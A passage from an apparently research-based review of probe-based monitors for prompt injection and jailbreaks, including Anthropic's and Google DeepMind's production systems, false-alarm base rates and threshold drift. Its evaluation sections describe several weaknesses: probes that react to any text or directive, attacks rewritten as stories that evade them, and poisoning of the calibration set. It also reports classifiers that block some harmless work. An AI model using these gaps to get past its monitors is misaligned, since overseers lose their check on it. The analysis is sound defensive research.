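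Fomin criticises TaskTracker for training and testing within the same datasets, which is only partly fair. The test attacks and some of the test passages came from collections absent from the training data. But the researchers built the training and test examples the same way, by inserting a task into a passage, so a probe could learn to detect the insertion.

The exposure probe meets Fomin's standard better. A version trained on AgentDojo with Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.965 on examples from two other benchmarks.

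### Shortcuts that matched controls expose

Testing on held-out datasets can't expose a shortcut that works in all of them. Researchers need matched controls for that, which are harmless inputs that share the attack's surface features. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, used such controls on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can operate websites from screenshots. They placed banners with malicious instructions on some screenshots and trained a probe to tell these from clean ones, which it did with an AUROC of 0.998.

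They then made three harmless versions of each banner, with the same position and size on the same screenshot, and tested whether the probe scored the malicious banner higher.

| Malicious banner compared with | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Clean screenshots | 0.998 |
| A coloured rectangle without text | 0.990 |
| A harmless instruction | 0.718 |
| Scrambled text of the same length | 0.489 |

The probe scored gibberish as highly as a malicious instruction, so it mostly detected banners with text, although the first row alone would suggest that it detected attacks. The third row is consistent with some sensitivity to meaning, but the researchers used only five harmless instructions. The whole test used only 20 recorded tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the last row runs from 0.327 to 0.647.

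Li and colleagues ran a different check on injections hidden in the text of a page or a tool result. They trained a classifier on four numbers: the step in the task, the total number of steps, the prompt's length, and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. A perfect AUROC of 1.000 was inevitable because adding an injection always lengthens the prompt.

The perfect score shows that a detector could pass this test without using the content at all. It doesn't show that the probe was measuring length. The probe scored only 0.705 on page text and 0.771 on tool results, so it clearly wasn't making full use of length. When the researchers compared the malicious text with harmless text of roughly the same length, the probe scored the harmless text higher in 70% of the page-text cases and 85% of the tool-result cases.

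Dong and colleagues respond to this work by treating the gap between a probe's scores on training data and on new data as a sign that the probe relies on shortcuts. The gap narrowed as they added training examples. However, a shortcut that worked equally well on both kinds of data would leave no gap. Detecting any command in a tool result, malicious or not, could be such a shortcut.

The researchers' attempt to interpret the probe suggests that it may detect directives in general rather than prompt injections specifically. They asked each model about 128 possible descriptions of its situation and checked which answers best tracked the probe's score and also predicted exposure. On Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, the best match was the description that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. "Prompt-injection risk is present" was not the best match for any of the eight models. Many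 legitimate pages and files contain directives, and a user may want an agent to follow them. Testing the probe on tool results with harmless commands in the same place and style would show whether it distinguishes them from injections.

The harmless inputs in the five-detector comparison only partly match the attacks. They have the same layout, so no detector could succeed by recognising it. But they differ in length and wording, and most of them may contain nothing that resembles a command.

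### A jailbreak detector judged by the same standard

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, report that jailbreaks produce recognisable patterns in eight models, among them versions of Llama, Mistral and GPT-J. For each layer, they stacked the internal states for many prompts into a three-dimensional array $\mathcal{X}$, with one dimension for the prompts, one for token positions and one for the numbers in each state. They then approximated the array as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

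$$\mathcal{X} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_r \circ b_r \circ c_r$$

The list $a_r$ gives the strength of pattern $r$ in each prompt, $b_r$ its strength at each token position, and $c_r$ its strength in each number of the state. The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying the three strengths together. Each prompt thus gets 20 strengths, which a small classifier uses to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. The classifier did this well in all eight models, even in early layers.

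They also used the classifier to defend an "abliterated" version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had lost its ability to refuse. While the model processed a prompt, the system skipped any layer whose states looked more than 70% likely to come from a jailbreak. By their count, this blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 ordinary prompts intact.

The test would not satisfy Fomin, because the training and test jailbreaks came from the same public collection. Many of them assign a persona or tell the model never to refuse, so they are often easy to recognise from their wording. The classifier's success in early layers is consistent with its relying on wording, since those layers mostly represent the surface of the text. The test also lacks the matched controls that Li and colleagues used. Without harmless roleplay prompts of similar length and style, we can't tell whether the classifier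 detects jailbreaks or just elaborate personas.

The figure of 78 is also hard to interpret as a safety result. Kadali and Papalexakis counted a jailbreak as blocked if the answer was harmless, cut short, repetitive or incoherent. Skipping layers can damage any answer, and the published results don't include a success rate for the same jailbreaks on the unmodified model. Skipping an equal number of randomly chosen layers would show how much of the effect came from the choice of layers.

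## Activation probes on live traffic

Attacks made up two thirds of the inputs in the five-detector comparison, but they are far rarer in live traffic, so a monitor there has to use little compute and raise very few false alarms. It must also work on kinds of input that its designers never collected. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a probe-based system designed for these conditions.

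### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were separate language models that checked the text going into and out of Claude. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what Claude may help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but they raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse more harmless requests.

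Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the replacement, which looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe that reads Claude's internal states from all layers at every token. The probe's score $z_t$ at token $t$ feeds into a moving average:

$$s_t = \alpha z_t + (1 - \alpha)\,s_{t-1}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much weight the newest token's score gets in the average. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, ordinary tokens score −4, and harmful ones score 4. One high score raises the average only to −3.2, but seven in a row take it above zero. The system can therefore ignore isolated spikes and still stop an answer partway through.

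Training such a probe is hard because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of one half on those words. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe's smoothed score was highest, so a low score on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange adds almost nothing to the training loss.

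When the score passes a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier examines the whole exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe keeps its say because its errors overlap less with the classifier's than those of two text classifiers do with each other.

The next table compares this system with the three that Cunningham and colleagues built before it. They paid people to attack each system, and counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

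| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk attacks per 1,000 attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that probes save computation, since they reuse numbers the model has already computed. Anthropic estimates that the whole system uses roughly 1% as much computation as the Claude Opus 4 traffic itself.

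The gain in robustness is less certain. Attackers found one high-risk attack in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the previous system's rate, we would expect 1.7 in that many attempts, and would see one or none about half the time by chance. For the previous system, experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a domain, but nobody found one for the final system in 1,736 hours of attempts.

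The refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, so it includes any real attacks that were refused, although the announcement calls it a rate for harmless queries. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, which means the second stage cleared more than 99% of the exchanges it received.

Neither source gives a detection rate for live attacks. Calculating one would require knowing how many attacks the system missed. The nearest figure comes from about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, of which roughly 1.4% succeeded against the probe alone. The other 98.6% includes attempts that would have failed without a monitor, so it is not a detection rate.

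### Google DeepMind's probe for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, looked for requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probe reads only the user's input, from one layer halfway up Gemini 2.5 Flash. A small neural network processes the state at each token, and each of the probe's ten heads turns the result into a value $v_j$ and a weight $a_j$. A head's score is the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens:

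$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

This system has two thresholds. It lets through requests that score below the lower one and flags those that score above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest, which make up about 8% of requests in the main configuration, though the figure in an appendix is 3%. Some versions of this system made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the margins of error are wide.

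The ten-token window was meant to fix a failure on long inputs. The training prompts were short, while Gemini accepts about a million tokens. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens, each scoring 5, sits among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, each scoring −1. The average over the whole prompt is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone, but the highest ten-token average is still 5.

Taking a maximum creates the opposite problem, because a longer prompt has more chances to raise a false alarm. If each token in a harmless prompt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues tried a design that took the maximum over single tokens, and it flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum is a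 compromise between the two approaches.

The table gives error rates in percent for three older designs, the probe they selected and a language model that reads the prompt.

| | Linear probe, plain average | Linear probe, moving average | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
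| False alarms: very long code prompts | 0.5 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Missed: very long attacks | 99.1 | 1.7 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Missed: attacks over several turns | 63.3 | 5.4 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 14.2 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The plain average and the attention probe missed nearly all the long attacks, although they did reasonably well on short ones. The moving average caught the long attacks but also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. Anthropic's probe also uses a moving average, but it was trained differently and uses all the layers, so this result may not apply to it. Cunningham and colleagues cut their recorded attacks to 20,000 tokens, so their test provides little evidence about very long inputs.

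Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe directly on long prompts. Its weighted error was 2.4%, slightly better than the selected probe's 2.6%, but training it took 22 times the resources. The selected probe works well on the long prompts they built by adding code repositories to short requests, but real long conversations may differ.

The redesign improved results much less in the last two rows. The training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, which may partly explain the weak result in the first of these rows. For the last row, another model hid each request in a story, and a grader confirmed that the answer was still harmful. The selected probe missed more than 40% of these, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

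Google DeepMind says this work informed probes that now run on user-facing versions of Gemini. It did not publish alarm rates from live use, so the table shows only test results.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attack, and a probe detects 90% of attacks and raises an alarm on 0.1% of harmless requests. Ten million requests then contain 100 attacks. The probe catches 90 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is

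$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1 - \pi)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.00001}{0.9 \times 0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.9\%$$

where $\pi$ is the share of attacks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is a real attack.

A second stage examines only the requests that the probe flagged. The next table uses invented rates and assumes throughout that the second stage detects 95% of the attacks it receives.

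| Arrangement | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Second stage wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| Second stage wrongly confirms 20% of false alarms | 86 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Looser probe: catches 99%, escalates 5.5%; second stage wrongly confirms 0.1% | 94 | 550 | 15% |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the two stages make the same mistakes. The probe and a text classifier may both wrongly flag a harmless chemistry question for the same reason, and then adding the classifier helps little. Anthropic's design therefore benefits from the low overlap between the two stages' errors.

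The last row shows the advantage of escalating flagged requests rather than refusing them. A probe that flags more requests catches attacks that a stricter one would miss and no later stage could recover. Its many false alarms use some computation but don't affect users unless the second stage agrees. Gemini's upper threshold removes this protection against false alarms for the highest-scoring requests.

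At Anthropic's published refusal rate of 0.05%, ten million requests would produce 5,000 refusals. If only 100 of the requests were attacks, at least 98% of those refusals would affect honest users. One wrong refusal in 2,000 requests may be tolerable, but a single alarm would be poor grounds for banning an account.

### Thresholds that stop working

These calculations assume that the false-alarm rate stays where the designers set it. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested whether old probes and thresholds still worked after 16 public model updates. Each threshold had been set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in the main comparisons.

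AUROC does not reflect this problem because it depends only on how the prompts rank. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. In the example above, a fifteenfold rise in the false-positive rate would turn 10,000 false alarms into 150,000.

Operators can correct the threshold for a new model by using that model to score a stored set of harmless prompts. This needs no new labels, but they have to protect the stored set from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a set of 1,000 with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold rose so far that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

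Agents are also difficult to monitor because one task gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, notes that a 5% false-alarm rate per step becomes 40% over ten independent steps. Gao also tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would carry out an injected command, counting ten attempts at the same task as one case. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained a successful attack. Two monitors set for a 10% false-alarm rate had actual rates of 18.7% and 20.0%.

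Setting a strict threshold reliably also takes more data than many tests contain. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no more than $f$, a designer needs at least $\log 0.05 / \log(1 - f)$ independent harmless cases. That is 59 cases for a 5% limit and 2,995 for the 0.1% limit in the base-rate example. The result holds only if live traffic resembles those cases.

### Detecting harm and detecting a mistake

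Anthropic trained its probe to detect exchanges that give dangerous help, and Google DeepMind trained its probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Neither probe measures whether the model has mistaken its task, the speaker or the setting. A classifier for harm could miss an injected command to forward an ordinary email, because the command might contain nothing harmful. It can also flag an authorised security test, as happened in the 2026 exercises.

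A monitor for mistaken identification would need to compare a readout of the model's interpretation with an independent record of the truth. Suppose a probe gives a passage a 90% probability of coming from the user. That would be a serious error if the passage came from a web page, and only the record shows where it came from. The record has to come from outside the conversation because an attacker can write false information into the text.

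For roles, the deployer's labels provide that record, and the comparison can run automatically on every tool result. But if a user pastes in an email, the software labels the whole message as the user's, including any commands a stranger wrote in the email.

The deployer usually knows the setting too, because it decides whether to run a test or serve the public. But it has to check the facts instead of relying on its plans. In the 2026 exercises, the models' statements would have matched Anthropic's plans. A company that sells access to a model may also not know whether a particular customer is running a test. Current probes are also poor at detecting what setting a model believes it is in, so even a deployer with a perfect record of the actual setting would have few reliable readings to compare it with.

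A complete record of the model's actual task exists only when the deployer sets the task. A company whose software always asks for a summary of incoming email can check whether a probe's reading of the model's task matches "summarise". In an open chat, the provider has only the user's words and can't tell from them whether the stated purpose is false. Verifying the user's identity can confirm only who is asking.

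Providers that have no record of a user's purpose rely on rules about content instead. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a probe and a second classifier for cyber misuse, with training data weighted towards long agent tasks. The system lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which mostly helps developers, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers do more often. This rule also blocks honest researchers who need to examine compiled programs. For the more capable Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work more often than Opus 5's do.
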